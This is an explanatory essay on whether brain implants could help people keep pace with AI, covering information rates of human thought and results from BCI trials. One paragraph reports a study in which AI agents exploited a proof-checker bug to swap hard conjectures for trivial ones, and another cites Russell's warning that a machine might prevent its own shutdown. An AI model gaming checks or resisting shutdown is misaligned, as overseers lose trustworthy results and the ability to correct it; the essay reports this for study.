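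A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Suppose two copies of a network both have a certain weight at 0.50. After processing different documents, one copy calculates that the weight should rise by 0.04 and the other that it should fall by 0.01. They average the changes and both set the weight to 0.515. When they do this for every weight, each copy learns from documents that only the other processed. According to Hinton, thousands of copies can train on thousands of different datasets in this way, which is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

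In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits each time they share. People have to use language. A teacher says things, and the students adjust their brains until they can say similar things, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". If a sentence carries about 100 bits, a trillion bits would fill ten billion sentences, which would take a teacher nearly 1,600 years at one sentence every five seconds.

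The comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because much of what the copies exchange is probably redundant, while a good sentence can convey a lot by drawing on what the listener already knows. But even if the figure were a thousand times too high, the lesson would take more than a year and a half without a break.

Weight sharing poses a harder problem for implants than slow communication does. Averaging works because the copies are identical, so each connection does the same job in every copy. No two brains are wired alike, and no brain is wired like an AI system. A person with a very fast link to a network would still have no matching weights to average, and would still have to learn what the network knows through its output. Kurzweil's digital extension of the cortex might join the exchange, but then the digital part would do the learning and the biological part would have to consult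 it.

Science, schools and libraries let people pool what they learn, and Licklider and Engelbart wanted to speed this up. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that the culture of superintelligent systems would eventually evolve much faster than ours, in which people have to put every idea into words that others must then interpret, losing information at both steps.

They also mention that a record of someone else's experience may not be enough to learn how to make decisions, because it can leave out what caused what. And they count continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from its work beyond the material it can process at once, among the large open problems. So the pooling that Hinton describes now happens mainly while developers are training a model. The millions of copies that answer questions every day do not automatically learn from one another. But when a better-trained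 model comes out, all its users can consult it at once and draw on the pooled knowledge without having learned it themselves.

### Why implants might add little

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014) that brain implants are an unpromising route to greater intelligence. One reason he gave was that brain surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. A patient with a severe disability may accept those risks, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit in return. Bostrom doubted that implants would provide one, since people can already get most of what a computer offers by looking at a screen and using their hands.

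His deeper objection was that the brain has to interpret whatever data it receives. The eye already sends it nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain, the visual cortex, extracts meaning from them. Sending more data would hardly make anyone think or learn faster unless the parts of the brain that interpret it also improved, and those parts make up almost the whole brain. An engineer who could build a replacement for all of them would have built a human-level AI, and could run it on an ordinary computer without any brain surgery.

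Bostrom's argument is strongest against devices that write into the brain, including Kurzweil's. It is weaker against Musk's proposal, because Musk thinks output is the worse bottleneck, and the eye's capacity doesn't help a person express herself. Some devices would also fall between a data cable and a complete artificial brain. A device that took over one mental operation, such as rotating shapes in the Tetris example, could help a person without being able to think on its own. How much such devices would add to general intelligence is unknown.

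Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, makes a similar argument about judgement in mathematical form. A machine connected to the brain can add as much processing capacity as engineers can build, but Kitamura assumes that the processing that makes a decision authentically the user's own must take place in the brain. The capacity for such decisions then depends on the brain's own processing capacity and on the flow of information between brain and machine. The brain must handle that flow itself, so the flow cannot exceed the brain's capacity. The capacity for authentic decisions therefore has a ceiling set by the brain, however powerful the machine becomes, and an AI system whose ability grows exponentially will eventually pass it.

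If the assumptions are right, a faster link helps only until the brain is fully occupied. But the model has no data behind it, and its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about authentic decisions. Patients consent to operations that they could not perform or fully understand, and few people would say that the decision was therefore not theirs. Kitamura proposes enlarging the biological side with organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, so that the user would merge with additional brain tissue as well as a machine, at some risk to their sense of identity.

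In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav points out that Bostrom's chapter is about building superintelligence with implants, not about whether implants would help people keep AI in line with their wishes. The chapter is sometimes used to settle that second question anyway. An implant could help with that without making anyone much cleverer, but niplav concludes that nobody has explained in enough detail how brain-computer interfaces would make AI go well.

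Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects that if people need brain surgery to survive their own technology, they have probably already gone wrong somewhere. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, his general account of the danger, suggests that the mistake is giving machines fixed objectives. Developers can't specify an objective completely or correctly, and a sufficiently intelligent machine will pursue it regardless, even preventing people from switching it off if being switched off would interfere. Russell wants developers to abandon this way of building AI.

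His objection concerns whether people should have to keep up with AI, and leaves open whether implants would let them. If AI systems reliably did what people wanted, a large gap in ability would be much less frightening, and few healthy people would have a reason to undergo surgery. Musk could answer that developers may not fix the design of AI systems in time and that implants are insurance. But implants would only work as insurance if they helped people keep up, which Bostrom doubts.

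### Using the advantages by directing AI

The best reply to the six advantages is that people can use them without having them in their own brains. A person who directs a system that reads a library in an hour can use its speed, just as a crane operator uses the crane's strength. On this view, it doesn't matter that brains can't be copied or upgraded, as long as each improvement in AI lets people do more by directing it.

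Falling costs support this reply because they make the advantages available to many more people. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a given job falls fourfold each year, which they consider a conservative estimate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. An individual could then commission research that only the largest companies can afford now. Her rivals could do the same, so she might gain no advantage over them, but she could get far more done than she can today.

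A crane operator can see whether the load has landed in the right place, but the better an AI system gets, the harder it is for the person directing it to tell whether it did what she wanted. Genewein and colleagues describe an "evaluation problem" in which people can no longer judge AI's work, or at least not quickly enough, once it exceeds human performance. They add that human feedback is slow and expensive, which creates pressure to let AI systems run with less of it. Both effects reduce how much the person directs the system.

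In a case study by Paglieri and colleagues, a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. When the problems got hard, one agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap the problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly among the agents. A person who looked only at the checker's results would have seen one success after another. But some of the agents objected, tried to alert the conference's organisers and eventually staged a boycott, so AI may be able to help people supervise other AI. The researchers thought the whistleblowers could have contained the cheating if they had been able to impose sanctions or call in the experimenters. If people relied on such reports, they would be directing AI partly on the word of other AI, and would need some reason to believe the whistleblowers over the cheats.

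### The abstraction barrier

AI might also stop pulling ahead because it reaches its own limits. Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks, including shortages of training data and money. The one that would most help people keep up is the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis proposed by team member Alexander Lerchner. Today's systems learn mainly from text and other material people have produced, so they may be limited to concepts people already have. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover fundamentally new concepts, because that requires a being that experiences the world and connects it with symbols.

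The team illustrates the idea with a thought experiment about a modern AI model trained on as much text as today's models, but with scientific content only from before Newton. They consider it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the concept of universal gravitation. The example is partly persuasive, but no individual person could have done it either. People needed centuries of experiments and argument, and the model gets neither. The example shows that old books are not enough, which is a weaker claim than that AI cannot form new concepts.

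AI systems have produced original mathematics, including many new proofs. Genewein and colleagues suggest that such work mostly recombines or explores ideas within a framework that people supplied, and that inventing a new framework, as the founders of quantum theory did, may be the mark of a true ASI. If they are right, the proofs narrow the hypothesis but don't refute it.

If the barrier is real and lasting, people will have something to contribute that AI lacks, and a person with AI could go on outperforming AI alone. One possible reason, given by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, is that people communicate so slowly that they have to form deep models of the world and of one another. But the barrier would not stop AI from getting faster, remembering more or running in more copies. Genewein and colleagues think that a large group of AI systems might become superhuman even if each one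 stayed near human level. They also note that new concepts have to be tested against the physical world, which takes time. That would slow AI down without giving people an advantage, because a chemical reaction takes just as long when a person runs the experiment.

With low confidence, they expect AI either to level off before it matches a median person across the board or to pass that point fairly smoothly and become a weak form of ASI. AI would stop exactly at human level only if several of the seven bottlenecks proved insurmountable. Even then, a plateau would only stop the gap from growing, and people would still have to improve to narrow it.

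## How fast a person can exchange information with a machine

Musk's case for implants rests on the premise that the link between a brain and a computer is too slow. Zheng and Meister (2024), neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, challenge this premise in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They used measurements from most of a century to estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. If thought is no faster than speech or typing, a faster link would carry little more information.

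### Counting the bits in behaviour

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can identify one thing among about a million, which is how good players win the game of Twenty Questions. The other player takes only a few seconds to think of that thing, so Zheng and Meister estimate that even unconstrained thought runs at 10 bits per second or less.

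The information rate counts only differences that matter to a task, such as which key a typist hits but not how hard. The information conveyed is I = H(A) − H(A|C), where H(A) is an observer's uncertainty about what the person will do next, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the context, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. For someone who copies a manuscript without mistakes, H(A|C) is zero, because anyone holding the manuscript could predict every keystroke.

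An expert typist copies about 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. At 5 characters a word and 1 bit a character, that makes 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second. Each of 32 equally likely keys would carry 5 bits, but a character of English carries much less because English is very predictable. A reader who has seen the start of a word can often guess the rest. Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

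Other activities give broadly similar figures:

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | A champion recalled 1,467 digits after 5 minutes' study | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second at 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits specify the arrangement, and inspection took 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
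| Listening to a talk in English | 160 words a minute at 1 bit a character | 13 |
| Memorizing a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits specify the order, and inspection took 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | The eye takes in 7 to 9 letters at each pause, at 1 bit a letter | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | Speed of speech times the information in it | 39 |
| Recognizing objects at a glance | Most viewers named two out of about 1,000 possible objects after half a second | 30–50 |

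The estimates range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, and 10 is a round number that stands for that range. Part of the spread comes from differences in method. English speech works out to 13 bits per second if each character carries 1 bit, while the study of 17 languages arrived at 39 because it allowed for less of the redundancy in language. Zheng and Meister also warn that some of their estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of two.

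None of this matters much compared with the billion bits per second that the senses take in. A cone, one of the light-sensitive cells in the eye, can signal about 270 bits per second, and 6 million of them together can signal about 1.6 billion. The brain therefore keeps roughly one bit in 100 million. A single neuron in the cortex fires a few times a second and conveys about 2 bits each time, so it transmits about as much as the whole person does.

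### The Musk illusion

Many people feel that far more goes on in their heads than they can get out through their mouths or fingers. Zheng and Meister call this the Musk illusion. In the next second a person could have any one of about 1,000 (2¹⁰) thoughts or take any one of as many actions. They happen one at a time, but because each is available, it feels as though they could all happen at once. Similarly, people mistakenly believe they see a whole scene in sharp detail because they find detail wherever they look.

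Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so the implant would be no faster than a telephone. They think the limit is in the brain rather than the fingers, because it also appears in tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. When champions solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, they spend about as long inspecting it beforehand as they do solving it. If their hands were the bottleneck, the solving would take much longer than the inspection. People also seem to follow only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could weigh them all at once would have an enormous advantage.

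The typing figure probably overstates how fast people can convey information, since a copyist doesn't have to think of anything to say. A writer who produces 1,000 words in an eight-hour day conveys about 0.2 bits per second, calculated the same way, but could have typed the words in under nine minutes.

But the evidence about implants is indirect. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) points out that every measurement used natural senses and muscles, so there might still be a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the head. Zheng and Meister don't know what in the brain sets the limit. They doubt that neurons are too noisy or too few. A realistic model of a simple decision needs only about 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. Their tentative explanation is that brains first evolved to steer animals towards food, and an animal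 can go only one way at a time. Until someone finds the mechanism, nobody can rule out an implant that bypasses it.

### What the figure leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he told The New York Times (2024), though he found the argument about conscious tasks and memories "pretty airtight". His objection shows that 10 bits per second does not describe everything the nervous system does, but it does little to support Musk's argument, because people are not struggling to communicate those unconscious signals to an AI system.

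Paradromics, which builds implants with high data rates and so has a commercial interest in the answer, has also replied. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, an essay for the company, Angle puts speech at about 40 bits per second and calculates that describing a person's posture alone takes about 465, assuming 14 groups of joints with 10 possible positions each, sampled 10 times a second (14 × log₂10 × 10 ≈ 465). Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* adds the example of a pianist who reads the score, listens to the sound and decides how to shape the music, all at once. The company says this must far exceed 10 bits per second.

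The posture calculation treats every position of every joint as equally likely at every moment, which is like crediting the typist with 5 bits for each key. But joints move together, and an elbow is usually close to where it was a tenth of a second ago. The pianist is a better example, but the company offers no measurement of her. Jiang explains how a few choices can produce such rich movement. A skilled cube solver decides only a few times a second which face to turn or which sequence to use, and practised movements, reflexes, the sense of touch and the cube's mechanism determine the remaining details.

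Angle's point about experience is stronger. He imagines a fairground game in which the player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a cat appears on a screen and into the right hoop when a dog appears. Each choice conveys one bit. A paralysed player could say "left" and let a robot throw the ball, but she would miss what makes the game fun. A blind person who wants to see her children's faces won't be satisfied with a spoken description, which Zheng and Meister recommend as a simpler aid than an implant. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't show that implants would help anyone think faster. Angle concedes that extra sensory input is unlikely to do so.

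### Why a slow message needs a fast recording

Companies often describe implants by how many electrodes they have or how much data they record, but neither figure is an information rate. Angle compares an implant to a police speed camera, which needs a sharp photograph to read a number plate but then sends only a few characters to the billing department. A photograph of a million pixels at 8 bits each contains 8 million bits, while the seven characters on a plate need only 56, though a 56-bit photograph would be too coarse to read them from.

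Jiang agrees that recovering a slow stream of choices may require vastly more raw data, because the relevant activity is noisy and spread across many neurons. High-capacity implants could therefore still be useful even if Zheng and Meister's estimate is right, but a device with ten times as many electrodes might make far fewer mistakes while conveying hardly any more choices per second.

Devices worn outside the skull pick up a poor signal, which limits how fast people can convey information. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, participants conveyed about 5 to 6 bits per second with an ordinary mouse and less than half a bit per second with a BCI that needs no surgery. Merge Labs, which also hopes to avoid surgery, would need a much better signal to attract healthy users.

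### From person to machine

For someone who cannot speak or move, the channel is the bottleneck, and even a slow implant can make a great difference. Healthy people already have speech, which conveys between 13 and 39 bits per second. The client who spent an hour telling an AI system about her house could not use a link ten times as fast, because she would have to convey at least 130 bits per second, far more than anyone in the table.

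Jiang expects real gains at first from implants that spare people the effort of moving and software that corrects errors or predicts the next word. Further gains would be harder. An implant that reads more of the brain also picks up words that the user is reading silently, considering or holding back, and movements that she prepares and then cancels. Sending all of this would raise the data rate, but much of it would not be what she wanted to say. She has to select and approve what goes out, which she can do only as fast as she can think.

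A more promising way to speed up output is to accomplish more with each bit. *Information Theory and Cognition* points out that information theory deals with the whole range of messages someone might have sent, whereas thinking deals with a particular message. A manager who answers yes to a well-prepared proposal conveys at most one bit but may settle a year's work. People who share a language, a history and a situation can convey a great deal in a few words, and the same could be true of a person and an AI system that knows them well. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralysed person could direct a robotic exoskeleton with a short spoken request for a sip of beer if the software could work out the rest.

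This approach needs no surgery and has no obvious upper limit. But it relies more on the system's guesses, and a user who cares about the details has to spend time on the input side checking those guesses.

### From machine to person

Musk regards input as the lesser problem, and he is partly right, since people read about three or four times as fast as they type (see table). But AI systems can produce text much faster than anyone can read it. A 3,000-word report, or about 15,000 characters, takes between five and a half and nine minutes to read at 28 to 45 characters a second. Listening to it at 160 words a minute takes nearly 19 minutes.

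Reading speed is limited mainly by the time people need to understand the text, not by the eye. Speed readers can skim 700 words a minute, but they understand less of what they read. Difficult material can take much longer to understand than to read. A mathematician may read a page in two minutes and spend the rest of the day working out whether the proof on it is correct.

*Artificial Stupidity* lists several limits on how people process information once it reaches them. People can hold only about seven concepts in working memory, and they face further bottlenecks in consciously perceiving things, keeping images in mind and acting on what they see. Delivering words faster would not ease any of these limits. An AI system could help by writing more clearly or leaving out what doesn't matter, if its user trusts it to decide what matters.

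Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed information at this rate day and night for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Hinton estimates that two copies of a large model can exchange a trillion bits in one go, which is about 30 times as much.

A device that wrote knowledge straight into the brain might let people skip reading. Jiang thinks this is unlikely to work for physical skills. A pianist's pattern of brain activity would be of little use to someone with different hands, different muscles and no practice at correcting their own mistakes. Brain stimulation might help that person learn faster, but they would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract concepts, and the case for a fixed limit is weakest here. Even if a device could do this, as Bostrom objected, the brain would still have to make sense of what it received.

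### Lawrence's embodiment factor

The slowness of communication may also have shaped the way people think. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, compares people with computers by means of a ratio:

embodiment factor = computing power ÷ communication bandwidth

For a desktop computer, he divides about 10 billion operations per second by about a billion bits per second and gets 10. For a person, he rounds an estimated maximum talking or reading rate of 60 bits per second up to 100. He then uses the computing power needed to simulate a brain, perhaps 10¹⁸ operations per second, as a stand-in for the brain's own, which gives a ratio of about 10¹⁶. He compares a person to a Formula 1 engine on bicycle tyres, and a computer to a go-kart with sensible tyres.

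People can't copy their states of mind to one another, so each person has to build a private model of the world and of the other people in it. Lawrence uses "model" to mean an abstraction that represents only some aspects of a thing. He argues that the narrow channel between people makes them think in abstractions, which let them communicate a lot while exchanging little information. He retells a scene that the playwright Beau Willimon described to him, in which a man comes home to find his partner sitting in silence and goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she realizes he knows that her mother has died. The sound carries almost no information, but she understands it because they know each other well.

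Lawrence presents much of this as speculation. Much of the brain's work goes into seeing and moving, and never becomes a thought that anyone could send. So although his ratio might seem to support Musk, because the brain computes so much and communicates so little, it is consistent with Zheng and Meister's view that people have no large backlog of thoughts to send through a faster connection.

If Lawrence is right, a much wider channel would also have a drawback. He says that a being able to share all its thoughts would arguably no longer be distinct from those it shared them with, and that people keep some freedom of action by keeping some of their motives private. That would be a reason to doubt Musk's hope that merging will solve the control problem, because a person can hardly act as a check on an AI system if she is no longer separate from it.

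### If the limit is the channel, and if it is the brain

If the channel is the limit, Musk's remedy should work, at least for a time. People with fast implants could give AI systems fuller instructions and correct them sooner. The score of a person working with AI would rise, and the team gap would shrink until something else, probably thinking, became the bottleneck.

If the brain limits how fast a person can exchange information with a machine, an implant would save a healthy user little more than the time she now spends typing or speaking. Suppose she works with an AI system for an hour, and spends 5 minutes typing, 25 reading its replies and 30 deciding what she wants. An implant that sent her words instantly would cut the hour to 55 minutes.

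The evidence suggests that the brain limits how fast healthy people can exchange information during conscious tasks, while paralysed people are limited by the communication channel. An implant could therefore succeed completely in paralysed patients without showing that it would let a healthy person communicate faster than by talking.

A limit in the brain is less of a problem for the tool version of merging, since Licklider and Engelbart didn't rely on a faster channel. But it still restricts how much a person can decide. At 10 bits per second, she can convey at most 288,000 bits in an eight-hour day, whether her AI system spends it drafting a letter or designing a power station. She could keep directing larger projects, but she would make a shrinking share of the decisions in them.

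## What brain implants have achieved, and how much of it is the machine's work

Brain implants have let people who cannot move or speak control computers and hold conversations, and one man has used his to keep a full-time job. The fastest users move a cursor about as well as an able-bodied person with a mouse, but no trial has yet reported that an implant made a healthy person more capable. All of these devices depend on software that works out what the user probably means, so the software accounts for part of their performance.

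### From firing neurons to words on a screen

An active neuron gives off brief electrical pulses, called spikes, that nearby electrodes can detect. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with 256 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech. Its user, known as T15, is a paralysed man with ALS whose speech only expert interpreters can understand. He is taking part in BrainGate2, a trial that several American universities and hospitals run together.

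T15's system counts the spikes at each electrode and measures the strength of the signal, which yields 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds. A decoder, a program trained on earlier recordings of his brain activity, converts these numbers into cursor movements, and another detects when he wants to click. To train the cursor decoder, he imagines moving his hand towards targets at known positions, so it can learn which patterns of activity go with which directions.

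Decoding speech takes an extra step. As T15 tries to say a sentence, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds how likely he is to be making each of the 39 basic sounds of American English. If "b" and "p" seem about equally likely, he might be saying "bat" or "pat", so a language model, which predicts what words are likely to appear together, searches for the most probable sentence, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words. When he finishes, a larger language model helps choose among the best candidates.

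The decoder receives 25,600 numbers a second, and T15 produces about 56 words a minute. That output is less than 5 bits per second when counted the same way as typing.

A decoder loses accuracy as the recorded activity drifts, for example when electrodes shift slightly. Neuralink's participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). In October 2026 the company announced that it had trained new software on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings, much of it without labels for what the user was trying to do. Some participants now need only about 10 minutes a week, and in one experiment a decoder calibrated about 20 months earlier was still usable. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) have also used AI to keep up with changes in the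 brain, which enabled a man with paralysis to move objects, according to UCSF Health's *How a Paralyzed Man Moved a Robotic Arm Using a Brain-Computer Interface*.

### Cursor control

Researchers often test cursor control with a grid of targets. The computer highlights one, the user selects it, and the computer highlights another. The score is called the achieved bitrate:

B = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

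N is the number of targets. The formula uses N − 1 because a real keyboard would need a delete key. It subtracts wrong selections from correct ones because the user would have to make another selection to delete each mistake. With 1,025 targets, a correct selection is worth log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Someone who makes 50 correct selections and 2 wrong ones in 60 seconds scores 10 × (50 − 2) ÷ 60 = 8 bits per second.

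The score depends on the grid as well as the user. Card and colleagues tested T15 with his implant and with an eye tracker, a camera that follows his gaze:

| Grid | Implant (bits per second) | Eye tracker (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 small targets | 2.90 | 0.80 |
| 6 × 6 large targets | 1.67 | 2.59 |

The eye tracker, which needs no surgery, did better than the implant with large targets but much worse with small ones. A laboratory could therefore make either device look better by choosing which grid to use.

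Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* notes that the best of three participants in a 2017 Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second, four times the previous record. According to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, Neuralink reported in July 2024 that its first patient, Arbaugh, had reached 9.51. In October 2026 the company announced a new record of 11.32, set by a participant known as P15. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports that the company puts the average for an able-bodied person using a mouse at 8 to 10 and claims that P15 outperformed most able-bodied people. Chip.pl cautions that these results come from Neuralink's own technical publication, and that laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods.

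If the result holds up, someone with an implant can point and click faster than most people can with a working hand. But the rate is close to the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour in general. After Neuralink's second implant, Musk predicted that the rate would exceed the world record "by orders of magnitude in the years to come". The company's best published score rose by 19% between July 2024 and October 2026.

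This slow growth shows that electrode counts are a poor guide to speed. Arbaugh scored 9.51 after most of his threads had come loose, with only about 15% of his electrodes (roughly 150) working. The slow growth doesn't prove that the brain is the limit, because noticing a target, reaching it and clicking take time however good the implant is.

Paradromics says that its Connexus implant exceeded 200 bits per second, 10 to 20 times the rates in the BrainGate and Neuralink trials. That figure comes from preclinical tests, in which no person was using the implant to communicate. In Angle's speed camera comparison, the company measured the quality of the photograph, not the length of the number plate. Paradromics' *Preclinical Research and Neural Signal Stability* reports four years of stable recordings, also from preclinical tests. Durability matters because replacing a failed implant would require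 another operation.

Using the Chinese implant NEO demands much less of a patient than controlling a cursor. The implant mainly has to detect when the wearer wants to close a hand, so that a glove can close it. NEO reached the market before Neuralink's or Paradromics' device. A reliable grasp is a large gain for a patient who cannot pick up a cup, even though signalling the intention takes few bits.

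### Speech and typing

T15's implant provides the best evidence about everyday use. Card and colleagues report that he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and communicated 183,060 sentences. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to set it up, and no researcher had to be present. He spoke to his family, wrote emails and worked full time. When he tried to speak aloud, he averaged about 30 words a minute. He later switched to mouthing silently, which he found less tiring, and his speed rose above 50 words a minute.

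Silent speech was faster but less accurate. In tests where T15 repeated sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99% of words right when he vocalized at about 31 words a minute, and 96.5% when he mouthed them at about 50. It did worse in free conversation, where it got 53% of his sentences exactly right at the first attempt. He corrected another 13% and rated 26% as mostly correct, leaving about 8% wrong. He judged strictly, counting a sentence as partly wrong if the screen showed "cat" when he meant "cats".

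Other participants have typed by attempting finger movements. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a BrainGate system that assigns each letter of an ordinary keyboard to an upward, downward or curling movement of a particular finger. The two participants, one with ALS and the other with a spinal cord injury, typed at up to 22 words a minute, which Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* compares to the speed of texting.

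| Method | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| T15 with a mouse worn on his head | 6.3 |
| T15 through an expert interpreter | 6.8 |
| BrainGate participants typing | Up to 22 |
| Neuralink participants typing | Up to 40 |
| T15's speech implant at home | 56 |
| Stanford speech implant | 62 |
| UCSF speech implant | 78 |
| Expert typist | 120 |
| Someone giving a talk in English | 160 |

T15 communicates about eight times as fast as he did through an interpreter, but only about a third as fast as someone giving a talk. The two faster implants in the table are older, and each got roughly one word in four wrong. Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute* describes the Stanford system, and Metzger and colleagues published the UCSF result in *Nature* in 2023. Since then, accuracy and independent use have improved, but speed hardly has. Neuralink hopes to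 reach 140 words a minute in a trial called VOICE, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

All of these systems rely on attempted movements, which a healthy person would simply make. An implant that decoded inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, would come closer to what Musk has in mind. MDLinx's *Breakthrough tech translates thoughts to speech* reports a Stanford study of four people, three with ALS and one who had had a stroke. Inner speech activated much the same brain areas as attempted speech but produced weaker signals, and the best accuracy for imagined sentences was 74%.

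### Writing to the brain

Researchers have also sent signals into the brain, mostly to restore a lost sense. In a 2021 paper in *Science*, Flesher and colleagues describe a man with paralysis who controlled a robotic arm through implants in his motor cortex. When the robotic hand touched something, the system stimulated the area of his brain that normally registers touch, and he felt it in his own hand. With this feedback he spent less time fumbling for a grip, and the typical time he took to pick up and move an object fell from about 21 seconds to about 10.

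Artificial vision is much cruder than natural sight. In 2021 Fernández and colleagues described an implant of 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a woman who had been blind for 16 years. Stimulating an electrode could make her see a spot of light, and with several spots at once she could recognize some letters and the outlines of simple objects. She could not have read a page this way, let alone faster than a sighted person.

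Memory is closer to what advocates of merging want to improve. Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded from the hippocampus, a region that helps form memories, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there. They identified the patterns of activity that accompanied successful memories, then stimulated the hippocampus with similar patterns while the patients studied new images. The patients' memory improved by about 35%. But Jacobs and colleagues (2016) found that stimulating the same region with a simpler, fixed pattern made memory worse, so the benefit seems to depend on closely copying the brain's own activity.

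The memory implant helped patients retain images, but they still had to study the images themselves. Nobody in these experiments received knowledge from a computer. Better memory for pictures falls far short of the added reasoning that Kurzweil forecasts.

The memory results also don't show that stimulation would improve memory in a healthy brain, because the participants had epilepsy, which often damages memory. In the cursor and speech implant trials, success means recovering an ability that most people have. P15's cursor record comes closest to an enhancement, but even if it is genuine, faster clicking would do little to narrow the gap between a person and an AI system.

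### When the software helps to steer

In shared control, software infers what a BCI user wants and completes part of the action. Neuralink has demonstrated a "teleporting" cursor that infers the user's intended target and jumps to it. T15's eye tracker gives milder help, pulling his gaze cursor towards the middle of nearby buttons. One Neuralink participant said that cursor control with the new software "felt effortless", according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. The software may be decoding the participant's intentions better or correcting more of what the participant does, and the two might feel the same.

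Shared control can make an otherwise useless signal useful. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system tested at the University of California, Los Angeles, that needs no surgery. It records brain activity through the scalp by electroencephalography (EEG), which gives a much noisier signal than electrodes in the brain. A decoder estimates what movement the user intends, and a second AI system, the copilot, infers the user's goal and helps the user reach it. The study involved three healthy people and one with a spinal cord injury, so an outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain regards it as a preliminary proof of concept.

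The copilot increased the rate at which healthy participants hit targets with a cursor 2.1 times, and the rate for the participant with paralysis 3.9 times. With the copilot, he also succeeded 93% of the time at moving four blocks with a robotic arm, a task he couldn't complete without it, according to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The healthy participants improved only compared with using the cap alone, and could presumably have done better still with a mouse.

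These figures measure augmentation, not how the person and the copilot divided the work. Suppose there are four blocks and four places to put them. Choosing a block and a place takes 4 bits, because there are 16 combinations. If the copilot knows where everything is, it can do all the reaching, gripping and lowering once it has those 4 bits. The person would then decide which block goes where but contribute almost none of the movement.

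One way to measure the person's contribution would be to feed the copilot meaningless brain signals. If it still moved the right blocks to the right places, the person would hardly be controlling it. Another would be to put an object on the table that the copilot had never encountered. The review recommends research on unknown targets. The copilot's task is much easier when all the possible goals are given in advance than it would be in an ordinary kitchen.

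A machine can fill in the details of a movement without taking control away from the user. Reflexes and practised movements do the same for a healthy arm, and people still consider reaching for a glass their own act. The user keeps control if the arm goes where they want and stops when they want it to. A copilot that is right 93% of the time may give a paralysed man more control over his surroundings than he had before, even though he controls less of each movement.

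### How much of the spelling comes from the brain

Language models raise the same issue for text. A BCI speller typically multiplies two sets of odds, one from the brain signal and one from a language model based on the text so far. Suppose a user has spelled "tha" and wants an "i", to write "Thailand". The brain signal favours "i" over "t" by 2 to 1, but the language model favours "t", which would make "that", by 20 to 1. The combined odds are 10 to 1 for "t", so the speller prints the wrong letter. If the system collected five independent brain signals of the same strength, together they would favour "i" by 32 to 1 (2⁵), enough to outweigh the language model's 20 to 1.

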